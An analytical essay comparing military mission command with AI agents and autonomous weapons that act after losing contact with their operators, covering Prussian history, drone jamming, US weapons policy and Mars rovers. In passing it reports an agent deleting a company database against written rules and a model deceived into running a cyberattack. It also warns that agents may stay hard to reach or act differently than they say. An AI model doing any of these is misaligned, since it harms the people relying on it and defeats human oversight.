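| Leave at 5:00 a.m. by the north road. | Purpose: the division's supply trucks have to cross the river tonight. |
| Reach the bridge by 6:30. Put one platoon on the east bank and two on the west. | Task: hold a crossing that can carry trucks until the last one is over. |
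| Stay until midnight, then return by the same road. | Limits: don't go past the ridge east of the river, because our artillery will fire on it from noon. |

Suppose a captain has orders to guard a bridge until midnight, and at 6:00 a.m. the enemy destroys the bridge and jams the radio. Detailed instructions would keep the captain guarding the site, whereas an order that explains that trucks need to cross the river would let the captain look for a ford. The captain can see that the bridge is gone, which headquarters can't. But the captain can't tell from the river bank that friendly artillery is about to fire on the ridge, so the order has to say to stay off it.

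The subagent in Sydney could get its clean-up order in the same form: "Free up space for tonight's backup without losing anything the company may need, and move doubtful files to the holding folder." This gives the subagent a reason to keep any customer records it finds. If the order were "Delete everything in these three folders that is older than 90 days", the subagent would also delete any old customer records stored there. The company should still withhold permission to delete customer records, in case the subagent misreads the purpose.

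The Army's manual lists seven principles of mission command. Three describe the people and their relationship: competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. Two concern what the commander writes: the intent, and mission orders that state results but not methods. The other two are a willingness to accept risk and disciplined initiative, which means following the plan until it no longer fits and then acting on the intent. A subordinate unsure whether to ask first or seize a passing chance should act if the action stays within the intent.

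The manual recommends different amounts of freedom for different operations. Landing troops by helicopter requires exact timing among several units, so the commander controls the flight and landing closely. A pursuit needs much less coordination and leaves subordinates more room for initiative. In either case, a commander can delegate authority but stays responsible for what subordinates do with it.

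German doctrine has gone further into the question of when to disobey. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, a German officer's history of the idea in his own army, separates three degrees of freedom:

| What the subordinate changes | When this is acceptable |
|---|---|
| The method | At any time, within the mission |
| The mission, but not the commander's intent | The situation has changed fundamentally, and there is no time or no way to ask |
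| The intent itself | No written rule; possible if the subordinate can't ask and sees an extraordinary opportunity or faces pointless losses |

The officer judges whether the situation has changed fundamentally by asking whether the commander would have given the same mission if he had known the current situation. The cut-off agent in Sydney makes the same kind of guess when it tries to predict what orders it would get from Toronto.

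### How Prussia came to delegate

Frederick the Great never commanded more than about 60,000 men in a battle, so he could direct it in person from a hill. After the French Revolution, armies grew much larger and had to spread out over many roads to move and find food. In October 1806 Napoleon's army crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. At Jena, the French marshal Ney joined the attack without orders and got so far ahead that neighbouring French units had to rescue him. A Prussian division in the same battle halted within range of French skirmishers to form a parade-ground line.

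The defeat gave reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau the chance to rebuild the army. They created a General Staff and a system of higher education for officers, and taught commanders to state an objective clearly and leave room for initiative. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the General Staff in 1857, put the idea into the army's instructions of 1869. Under these instructions, senior commanders were to order no more than absolutely necessary, and the higher the level an order came from, the shorter and more general it was to be.

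The drill regulations of 1888 extended this freedom to the lowest levels. In the foreword, the emperor threatened to retire officers who restricted it, whereas superiors were to correct tactical misunderstandings by teaching. The 1906 edition required subordinates to set aside an order that no longer fit the situation, and made them fully responsible for doing so. It also treated failing to act as worse than choosing the wrong action. Germans came to call the approach *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics.

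### Königgrätz, 1866

Sonnenberger's account of the battle of Königgrätz, which decided Prussia's war against Austria, is detailed enough to measure the delays.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2, evening | Patrols of the Prussian First Army find the Austrians near Königgrätz |
| 9:30 p.m. | The First Army sends a messenger to ask the Second Army for help, and soon afterwards another to wake Moltke and the king |
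| During the night | Moltke and the king decide that the First Army will hold the Austrians in front while the Second attacks their right flank |
| July 3, 4:00 a.m. | The order reaches the Second Army's headquarters; on the way, the messenger has left a letter with one of its corps, the I Corps |
| 9:30 a.m. | The I Corps begins to move |
| About noon | Prussian troops in a wood called the Swiepwald are close to defeat when part of the Second Army arrives |

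The order arrived about six and a half hours after the first report. I Corps then lost at least another five and a half hours. The letter permitted its commander, Albert von Bonin, to advance before his direct superior's orders came, but he waited for them. Constantin von Alvensleben of the 1st Guards Division heard the guns and marched towards them without orders, and his troops relieved the men in the Swiepwald. Bonin's leading troops arrived just in time to contain an attack by the Austrian reserves.

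Commanders could follow the old rule "march to the sound of the guns" without a message from the centre. It worked here because Alvensleben could infer from the sound roughly what Moltke would have told him. The king awarded Alvensleben Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

Such stories are evidence of what the Prussian army wanted its officers to do, but not of how often acting without orders succeeded. The General Staff selected this one for publication, and Sonnenberger concludes that it chose its examples to encourage initiative. The Staff even praised a failed attack at Missunde in 1864 that caused nearly 200 casualties at a river crossing Moltke had considered very difficult.

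American paratroopers had even less contact with their commanders when they landed in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 of them far from their targets. They knew they were there to protect an amphibious landing, so small groups cut telephone lines and attacked whatever enemy forces they found. According to the U.S. Army, some German reports gave ten times their true number. The scattering made them harder to count, an advantage that few other cut-off agents would have.

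### Two corps and one late order

Neither side meant to fight at Wörth in Alsace on August 6, 1870, a few weeks into the Franco-Prussian War. The Crown Prince of Prussia, who commanded the German Third Army, expected no battle before the next day, but one started anyway, as Moltke recounts in *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* (2022 edition).

A brigade commander sent troops across the river Sauer to seize a crossing, and the artillery of both sides joined in. This fight lasted half an hour, but a Bavarian corps to the north had instructions to strike the French flank if it heard guns at Wörth, so it attacked. The Prussian V Corps in the centre heard fighting to the north and south and brought up its artillery to stop the French from turning their full strength in either direction.

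Then an order arrived from the Crown Prince to do nothing that would bring on a battle. General von Kirchbach of the V Corps judged that he could no longer break off without obvious disadvantage and fought on, but the Bavarians obeyed and withdrew. Kirchbach's frontal attack could hardly succeed without support on a flank, which the Bavarians had been in position to give. Another corps attacked on the other flank instead, and the Germans won a bloody battle.

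Kirchbach and the Bavarians each had a good reason for their actions, but the combination was dangerous, as when one of two servers in Sydney executes a "stop" command and the other keeps running. The Crown Prince could have reduced the danger by adding instructions for when a corps was already fighting, for instance that its neighbours should support it. The prearranged signal, the sound of guns, also failed because it didn't distinguish a half-hour skirmish from a battle.

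### The general who spoiled the plan

On the same day, contrary to Moltke's plan, General von Steinmetz's First Army fought at Spicheren, about 65 kilometres away. Moltke wanted the Second Army to hold the French in front while the First Army struck their flank and rear. Steinmetz instead advanced straight at the French, across roads reserved for the Second Army. Sonnenberger writes that this separated the Second Army's main body from its leading units and ruined the plan to encircle the French just inside their border.

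By Moltke's account, Steinmetz marched his whole army towards the Saar to solve a local problem. His troops had spread into villages that the Second Army needed, and the villages further north were full. The march solved that problem but damaged a plan that depended on armies he couldn't see. The agent at PocketOS likewise fixed its login problem in a way that harmed the company.

The Germans won at Spicheren, but they lost two men for every French casualty. At Königgrätz, the Austrians had lost four men for every Prussian casualty. Initiative doesn't explain the whole difference, since the French had excellent long-range rifles in 1870. But the German attacks were also often unimaginative, and nobody had planned them as part of the larger operation.

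Moltke responded by taking back control of the roads. For the following days, only the royal headquarters could assign roads to an army or reassign them, while army commanders still decided how to carry out their orders. The armies could get in each other's way on the roads, much like driverless cars at the junction where they wait for a time slot. During the later pursuit of the French, when the armies interfered with each other less, he went back to general directives.

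Steinmetz also concealed the location of his headquarters to protect his independence. In August 1914, Hermann von François had orders to defend Königsberg in East Prussia but attacked the Russians at the border instead, without telling his superiors. They learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won, and nobody punished him. A subordinate who likes independence has a motive to be hard to reach, so a designer shouldn't assume that every silence is a network fault or let an AI agent control its own reporting.

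### Did slow messages create the doctrine?

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) gives a common explanation that armies outgrew their communications and reformers such as Moltke adopted commander's intent in response. Some military texts of the time support this explanation. The US Army's regulations of 1905 warned against detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived. The German writer Clemens Spohn, translated in *Commander's Intent*, advised officers to issue every order in war as if a messenger carrying a revision would never get through.

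Slow messages can't fully explain mission command. Frederick the Great directed his battles centrally, though his mounted messengers were no faster. Later armies were larger, and their parts were farther apart. French commanders in 1870 also had large armies and faced similar delays, yet Sonnenberger, following the historian Robert Citino, contrasts their passivity with the Prussians' readiness to act. The Prussians had spent decades training officers to act on their own initiative, which suggests that delay makes initiative necessary but that officers need training to exercise it.

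The rules for small units are further evidence. A company with one platoon in the skirmish line covered about 150 steps in each direction, so a message could cross it in a minute or two. The regulations still gave its junior leaders freedom, mainly because modern rifles and artillery had forced soldiers to spread out and take cover. Officers were also likely to be shot, so others had to be able to take over.

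Moltke gave another reason to delegate, unrelated to distance. He wrote that a commander who keeps intervening "multiplies his own tasks" until he can no longer complete them all. The Army's current manual makes a similar point, that no one person can keep up with the number of decisions a battle requires. A backlog of this kind left Waymo's cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out.

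The US Army gave mission command new emphasis after 2012, when it already had radios and satellites, which suggests that slow messages weren't the main reason for the doctrine. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, attribute the new emphasis to Iraq and Afghanistan, where central control couldn't keep pace with the complexity of the fighting. The doctrine therefore looks like a response to long loop times, of which slow messages were one part, and to the fact that the people on the spot often know more than central commanders.

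### What better links do to delegation

A better communication link lets a commander correct mistakes sooner, but it also makes it easier to interfere. During the battles around Metz in August 1870, the Prussian royal headquarters was in close contact with the Second Army and went as far as directly controlling individual corps. This was justified because several armies had to act together, and it ended when that was no longer necessary.

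In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke the Younger led the German General Staff and directed seven armies in the west from Koblenz and then Luxembourg. On September 1 and 2 his headquarters received no reports from the First or Second Army. He had earlier let the Second Army's commander coordinate the three armies on the right. According to Sonnenberger, that commander failed to combine their movements, and they missed a chance to destroy the French Fifth Army as a result. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* argues that Moltke needed either a permanent direct link to his army commanders or another level of command between him and them. The extra level would have shortened the time between reports and orders by moving some decisions closer to the front.

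Several American officers believe that modern communication links have made senior commanders more likely to interfere. In a paper summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, Corrado (2025) describes commanders who watch a battle through live data and feel compelled to step in when a subordinate does something slightly unexpected. Over time, subordinates get out of the habit of deciding for themselves. Yoon (2021) adds that centralised operations centres spread responsibility over large staffs, which makes individuals avoid risk. Matei and Reed warn that the visibility AI provides can tempt leaders to closely supervise every tactical decision.

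These arguments draw on experience and doctrine, not on measurements of how often commanders interfere. In the same collection, McDonald (2025) takes the opposite view, that a shared live picture can help subordinates act independently because they can see what their neighbours are doing. Kirchbach, for example, would have benefited from knowing that the Bavarians were about to leave.

Factors other than communications also undermine delegation. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", and senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training that left junior leaders little to decide. How much to delegate will become a more pressing question with the Army's new command network. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes it as ready for use across the force, with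 shared data and AI tools at every level from the individual soldier to the corps. Such a network could support either central control or delegation, so the Army would have to decide which decisions senior officers should leave to subordinates even when they can see everything.

### What an AI agent would have to supply

According to the Army's manual, mission command requires competent subordinates who share an understanding of the operation with their commander. They must also trust others, be trustworthy themselves, and answer afterwards for their actions.

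Competence is the easiest of these for an AI agent to supply. The Army assesses it through repeated exercises, and a designer can test software far more often and more cheaply. Copies of one model resemble each other more than officers from the same school do, so testing one copy gives some evidence about the others. But mission command matters most in unforeseen situations, which tests are bound to miss. The sepsis experiment also found that a team of agents could perform much worse than a single agent running the same model.

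Shared understanding is harder to achieve. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could state an intent to a swarm of machines if both had "a common set of contextual reference points". Soldiers get theirs from map exercises, war games and years of working together, and Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record this experience as data that machines can use. A language model can learn the published manuals without such data, but it would probably miss what a particular commander means by "hold the crossing if you can".

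Before the link breaks, a commander can check whether a subordinate has understood an order by asking for a plan. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied with his plan and added that he would keep the enemy too busy to send troops against Grant, so Grant could tell that he had understood. A designer can likewise ask an agent for its plan, including what it would do if the main assumptions failed. The answer would expose many misunderstandings, though an agent may not act as it says it will.

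Under mission command, the commander must be able to rely on the subordinate, and the subordinate must be able to count on the commander's support after an honest mistake. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it may need less reassurance. Establishing trust in the agent is harder. In another paper in the Air University collection, Catt (2021) warns that people may rely on an unreliable system or ignore a reliable one. An officer also builds a reputation over years, whereas an update can replace a model overnight, and the earlier record then describes a different agent.

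An AI agent can't be held accountable for its decisions as a commander can. In 1914 the German army dismissed General von Prittwitz after he lost his nerve and ordered a retreat from East Prussia. A company can switch off an agent that has done badly, but this doesn't hold anyone to account, and there is little reason to expect the threat of being switched off to make the agent more careful. Responsibility stays with the people who deployed the agent and set its limits. Detailed records help them explain what happened, but Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, point out that knowing which data a system relied on doesn't justify its decision.

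The Prussian regulations treated inaction as worse than a mistake, a principle that should probably not carry over to AI agents. It makes sense when waiting may lose a battle, but for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, a mistake is usually worse than inaction. A designer could instead let the agent depart from its orders only to stop, ask for help or take a reversible step. Alvensleben's march would mostly have met this condition, since an unneeded division can march back, but Steinmetz's attack would not.

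### Writing the intent into software

*Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), a Breaking Defense article by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, proposes building the commander's intent into the software. Annett and Giordano argue that the usual safeguard of having a person approve each use of lethal force is insufficient. By the time a strike comes up for approval, the system may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, which leaves the person a narrow choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

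The SYNTHComm model translates intent into constraints and weights that act on every decision. Its description uses the mathematics of signals, with A(f) representing the agent's behaviour, split up by how quickly its parts change. Low frequencies are things that should stay stable, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies are quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part depending on the mission and the acceptable risk, like the bass and treble controls on a stereo. The result, S(f), is what the system actually does.

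The proposal would put the commander's judgement where the agent acts, so it would keep working without a link, but it is far from a design that an engineer could build. The article's text defines S(f) as the system's behaviour, while its diagram caption defines it as supervisory constraints. It also isn't clear why speed of change should separate good actions from bad ones. Braking for a child and firing at a hospital are both quick reactions, and no setting for high frequencies would permit one and prevent the other. A constraint on what the system may target would distinguish them, but the frequencies would then add little.

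An earlier description of the model, in INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, is more concrete. Systems have more latitude to collect and classify information, but they need immediate human approval to choose and engage targets. This is easier to apply and check, but approval requires a working link. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, have since applied the model to the Army's planning process and assigned roles to commanders, staffs and AI systems at each stage. Delay is less of an obstacle in planning, which mostly takes place while people can still talk to each other.

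In a 2025 essay, Annett and Giordano call the commercial idea of "autonomous agents as primary drivers" fundamentally inappropriate for military command. They argue that a system can exceed the commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They also fear that two opposing systems could react to each other faster than people can follow, and they value human commanders partly because commanders can slow things down.

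The two positions are compatible if SYNTHComm only sets limits. But mission command requires more than staying within limits. Alvensleben did something that nobody had ordered, and the army decorated him for it. If unanticipated behaviour counts as a fault in a machine, the machine can follow standing rules and choose among approved methods, but it can't take the initiative as Prussia trained its officers to do. Treating such behaviour as a fault may well be right for weapons, but whenever events go beyond what its designers expected, the machine would fail in much the same way as the captain guarding the rubble.

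Neither Jensen and Kwon nor the Breaking Defense article reports testing a language model on an order like this. The sepsis experiment comes closest, since some of its teams worked from a safety document written in advance. A direct test could give agents both versions of the bridge order, cut the link and then change the situation. In some runs the bridge would be gone, and the agent should look for another crossing. In others the change would only look important, and the agent should stick to the plan. These runs matter as much as the others, because an agent that abandons its orders at every surprise would score well when the bridge is gone but behave like Steinmetz when it should stick to the plan.

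## Drones and weapons that lose their radio link

Opponents deliberately cut the radio links of armed drones, so the drones often have to act without contact while the situation changes. Jamming drowns out the radio signal with noise, which creates a partition between the drone and its operator. The drone then has to keep acting on old orders or stop until the link returns.

An accidental partition is unrelated to what the agent is doing, but an opponent chooses when to cut the link. Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes and loses its link for the last two, while it is over the target. The link worked for 93% of the flight, but not when the operator would have decided whether to attack. Average reliability is therefore a poor guide to whether a link will work when it is needed if an opponent wants to break it.

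An opponent can also learn what the drones do when they lose the link. If they fly home, a jammer protects everything near it. If they start choosing targets themselves, the opponent can put out decoys, and the operator can't call off the drones that attack them.

### Alternatives to autonomy

Russia and Ukraine routinely jam each other's drones. One response has been software that keeps a drone on a target its operator has already picked, so the attack can still succeed if the link drops late in the flight. As of 2025, people still steered most of the two armies' drones, and software that searched for its own targets was much rarer than software that followed a target the operator had picked.

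Both armies also fly drones that unroll a long optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the operator can see and steer until the end of the flight, even in places where jamming had seemed to rule out control. However, the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

A designer has at least five options for a drone that may lose its radio link:

| Option | Who chooses the target | Main drawback |
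|---|---|---|
| Use a fibre instead of radio | The operator, during the flight | Limited range, and the fibre can break |
| Return home | Nobody | The opponent can stop any attack by jamming |
| Call off the attack and land or crash somewhere harmless | Nobody | The same, and the drone may be lost |
| Continue to a target the operator has already chosen | The operator, before the link failed | The situation may have changed |
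| Look for a new target | The drone | The drone may attack the wrong thing |

Only the last option lets the drone choose its target. Jamming makes this option necessary only if giving up the attack is unacceptable, no other link will work and the operator can't choose the target in advance. These conditions are more likely to occur together when the drone is far from the operator, beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable, and the target is moving. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical because US forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

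Continuing to a chosen target after the link fails is a compromise that gets worse with time. Suppose parked tanks stay for 20 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. A tank has a 95% chance of still being there one minute after the link fails, but only a 22% chance after half an hour. If the tank has left, the drone can give up. It is more dangerous if the tank is still there but an ambulance has pulled up beside it, because the operator would have noticed the ambulance and the drone may not.

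### What US policy requires when the link fails

The main US rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive has no clause specifically about lost communications, although the 2012 version it replaced did. That version required semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms, or integrated with them, to be designed so that if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and attack any target that had not already been selected.

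The clause was limited to semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It did not cover autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. It also allowed a jammed drone to go on and attack a target its operator had chosen earlier.

The 2023 directive gets a similar result from its definitions. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets. If a software update lets a drone look for new targets when it loses its link, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and normally needs a review by senior officials. Applied to a jammed drone, the categories work out like this:

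| What the drone is designed to do without a link | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the tank its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack a particular formation of tanks its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any tank it finds in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |

The senior review requires three officials to approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group must approve it again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

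Removing the clause may still have made a difference, because the clause gave engineers a direct rule about what a weapon must not do in a foreseeable emergency. The current directive covers that emergency more generally. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, as its predecessor did according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and requires designers to reduce the risk of attacks on unintended targets to an acceptable level. But it adds that this doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

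Another rule is closer to a safe fallback. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get input, so it must stop when it reaches either limit, but the rule doesn't require it to stop before then just because it lost the link.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise that judgment before launch. As War on the Rocks points out, it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. People often take the directive to be stricter than it is. For example, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) says it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems.

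These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the secretary of the risks of a rushed update, particularly if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

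The Pentagon has also pressed companies to accept fewer restrictions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

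### A pause that ends in inaction

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute that policies such as the directive set a requirement but don't provide a mechanism for meeting it. If a weapon acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, the commander is responsible for a decision that nobody made. Oktenli calls this an authority gap.

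His proposal has three parts. A separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI system doesn't control, decides whether an action is permitted. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a limited time for authorization and aborts if it doesn't get it. The system's freedom depends on what the action could harm, so a drone might move or collect sensor data on its own but need a person's explicit approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

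A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose one detects what looks like a rocket launcher 100 metres from a hospital and requests approval to attack, but the link is down. If it is designed to wait 20 seconds for approval, it breaks off when that time runs out. In a system that attacks unless the operator objects, the same silence would allow the attack to go ahead.

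Putting the check outside the model is the best-supported part of the proposal. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was working on an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of a campaign against roughly thirty organisations. An opponent who can deceive a model can probably deceive safeguards inside it too, and the PocketOS deletion showed that an agent can ignore written rules even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

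A separate check that relies on the model to recognise hospitals will permit a strike whenever the model misclassifies a hospital as a warehouse. A list of protected places, loaded before launch, would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't cover an ambulance that has just arrived.

Oktenli also warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, so a control that checks each step separately will miss it. Scaling permission to the stakes only partly solves this. A drone could follow a vehicle, report its position and block its road using only low-stakes permissions, leaving the people inside exposed to an attack by another drone. The mechanism would have to track the whole sequence, which is harder than counting steps against an action budget.

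Oktenli rejects slowing autonomous systems down to human speed because that would give an advantage to an opponent who doesn't. But the main drawback of requiring approval during the flight for every important strike is that an opponent with a good jammer can prevent all of them. A commander could avoid this by approving a particular strike before launch. That approval should expire, because it would go out of date in the same way as the choice of the parked tank.

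### When holding fire is deadly

Pausing and then doing nothing makes sense when an attack can happen later or not at all, but it could kill the crew of a ship under missile attack.

Suppose a ship's radar first detects five missiles when they are 15 kilometres away and approaching at 300 metres per second, so they will arrive in 50 seconds. At 14 seconds per decision, the loop time assumed for the PocketOS deletion, a person would need 70 seconds to decide about all five. A trained crew would probably be faster than people supervising a web browser, but a large enough attack would still leave them too little time.

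Under the US directive, an autonomous weapon doesn't need the senior review if it defends a staffed installation, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The weapon may select only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people), and an operator must be able to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A separate exception covers weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels.

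An operator aboard the ship can reach the weapon by cable, so radio jamming doesn't affect their connection. However, the exception also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the operator. If their only link is by radio, jamming removes the operator's ability to intervene, which helped justify the exception. The designer then has to decide whether the weapon should keep firing without supervision.

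A weapon that fires by default can also kill the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Both aircraft were materiel as the directive uses the term, but that classification did not protect their crews.

The right default therefore depends on the harm of a wrong attack, W, and the harm of wrongly holding fire, M. If p is the probability that the object is a real threat or a lawful target, attacking has the lower expected harm when

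p > W / (W + M)

Some invented values show how much the threshold can vary:

| Situation | W | M | Attack only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone sees what may be an army truck or a bus, and could attack a truck another day | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| A ship's radar shows what may be a missile or an empty decoy | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| A ship's radar shows what may be a missile or an airliner | 200 | 100 | 67% |

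Holding fire is a sensible default for the drone, but not for the ship facing a missile or a decoy. In the third case, neither default is safe, and better identification would help more than any rule about silence. The formula can't settle whether an attack is lawful, because the law of war protects civilians even when attacking has the lower expected harm. It does show that Oktenli's scheme, which scales a system's freedom mainly to the harm an action could do, also needs to account for the harm of waiting.

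A defence system could keep his other two ideas. A mechanism outside the model might let the system fire only at objects approaching the ship fast, within a few kilometres, and only while the crew has switched it to automatic. The system could then act within seconds without giving the model authority over anything else.

### Limits set before launch

Limits on targets, area and duration still work when the link fails because the weapon can enforce them without receiving a message. They also reduce the number of mistakes it can make. Suppose civilian vehicles that resemble the target appear at a rate of one per square kilometre every ten hours, and the weapon's software mistakes one in 20 of them for the target:

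| Area searched | Time | Similar civilian vehicles expected | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 square km | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 400 |
| 50 square km | 2 hours | 10 | About 4 in 10 |

The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the smaller area and shorter time reduce the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 200. Limiting the type of target can also reduce mistakes, because few civilian objects look like a warship or a radar station, whereas many look like a truck.

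An area limit is easier for an opponent to defeat than a time limit, which needs only a working clock. The weapon must know where it is to stay inside an area, and the US directive lists spoofing, or false signals, among the possible causes of failure. Civilians can also enter the area after the commander has approved it. A short time limit helps with both problems because the weapon has less time to drift and the commander's information is more recent.

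Annett and Giordano describe the effect on command as a shift of human judgment from the moment of action to design and authorization. They regard this as a loss because nobody deliberates when force is used. The article in War on the Rocks recommends that policy emphasise the judgment people exercise before they deploy a weapon. Both descriptions fit a drone with preset limits. Such a drone can still follow its commander's intent when its radio link is jammed, but only in situations the commander anticipated.

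The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use them, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

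This last demand is the hardest to reconcile with jamming, because an operator can't switch off a weapon that receives no messages. A weapon could come close to meeting the demand by ending its attack when the link fails, but this is Oktenli's default and has the same drawback. The US directive avoids the conflict by letting the weapon continue within whatever time and area commanders and operators intend. It also has no general ban on targeting people.

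Governments describe the human role in different terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgment and care, and to clear human responsibility. The UK requires "appropriate human oversight", though its wider doctrine also uses "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies whether a commander exercises enough control by setting limits before launch if the weapon then loses its link.

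In November 2026, states tried to agree on what to do next about autonomous weapons at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states wanted new law, but the conference decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

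The talks ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states agreed only to work out an instrument by consensus, and it may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. If the Pentagon keeps to its yearly schedule, it should have reviewed its own directive at least twice by then.

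## Spacecraft, from Mars rovers to interstellar probes

Communication with a Mars rover has a long but predictable delay. Nobody jams the link, and operators usually know in advance when they will next be able to contact the rover. A rover without instructions can normally stand still without harm. These conditions have let engineers hand decisions over to rovers gradually, over several decades. Engineers would have far less opportunity to learn from mistakes with a probe at another star, because a message and its reply would take more than eight years.

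### Move and wait

In the 1960s, engineers at MIT studied how well a person could operate a mechanical hand that responded late, as one on the Moon would. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with delays of up to about three seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, also tested more complex tasks. Without being told to, most operators adopted a strategy that Ferrell called "move-and-wait", in which they made one movement and held still until they had seen its result before making the next.

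Waiting prevents the kind of overshoot that made the trucks swing back and forth, but it takes longer. In simplified form,

completion time = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

where the delay covers the round trip. Suppose a task takes five seconds without delay and needs six waits, and the operator reacts in 0.2 seconds:

| Where the hand is | Round-trip delay | Completion time |
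|---|---|---|
| Next door | None | 5 seconds |
| On the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 22 seconds |
| On Mars | 20 minutes | 2 hours |

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the experiment with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He created the delay by recording the camera's picture on one video machine and running the tape to a second machine 26 inches away, which played it 3.5 seconds later. Three students who had never used such an arm stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted plates over pegs. All three adopted move-and-wait. Their first movements were too large, but they improved with practice. Delay mattered most in the final positioning, which took many small movements, each followed by a wait. Holding still while waiting was also difficult, because breathing could shift the control.

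The best way to save time is to reduce the number of waits, since a faster operator wouldn't help much. In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving goals to a computer at the far end instead of sending it each motion. The operator might tell it to pick up the block, and the computer would track the hand and correct its movements locally. If the six waits became one, the task on Mars would take 20 minutes instead of two hours. But the computer would have to recognise the block and detect if the hand dropped it.

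### A rover's working day

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates Perseverance, a rover that landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021. Its operators work in a cycle that usually takes about a day. The rover sends images and data on its condition, mostly through spacecraft orbiting Mars. Scientists choose what to study next, and specialists called rover planners work out how to get there. They mark the route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They check the commands in a simulation, then send them to Mars through a network of large radio antennas. The rover carries out the plan without contact and reports the results, which the operators use to make the next plan.

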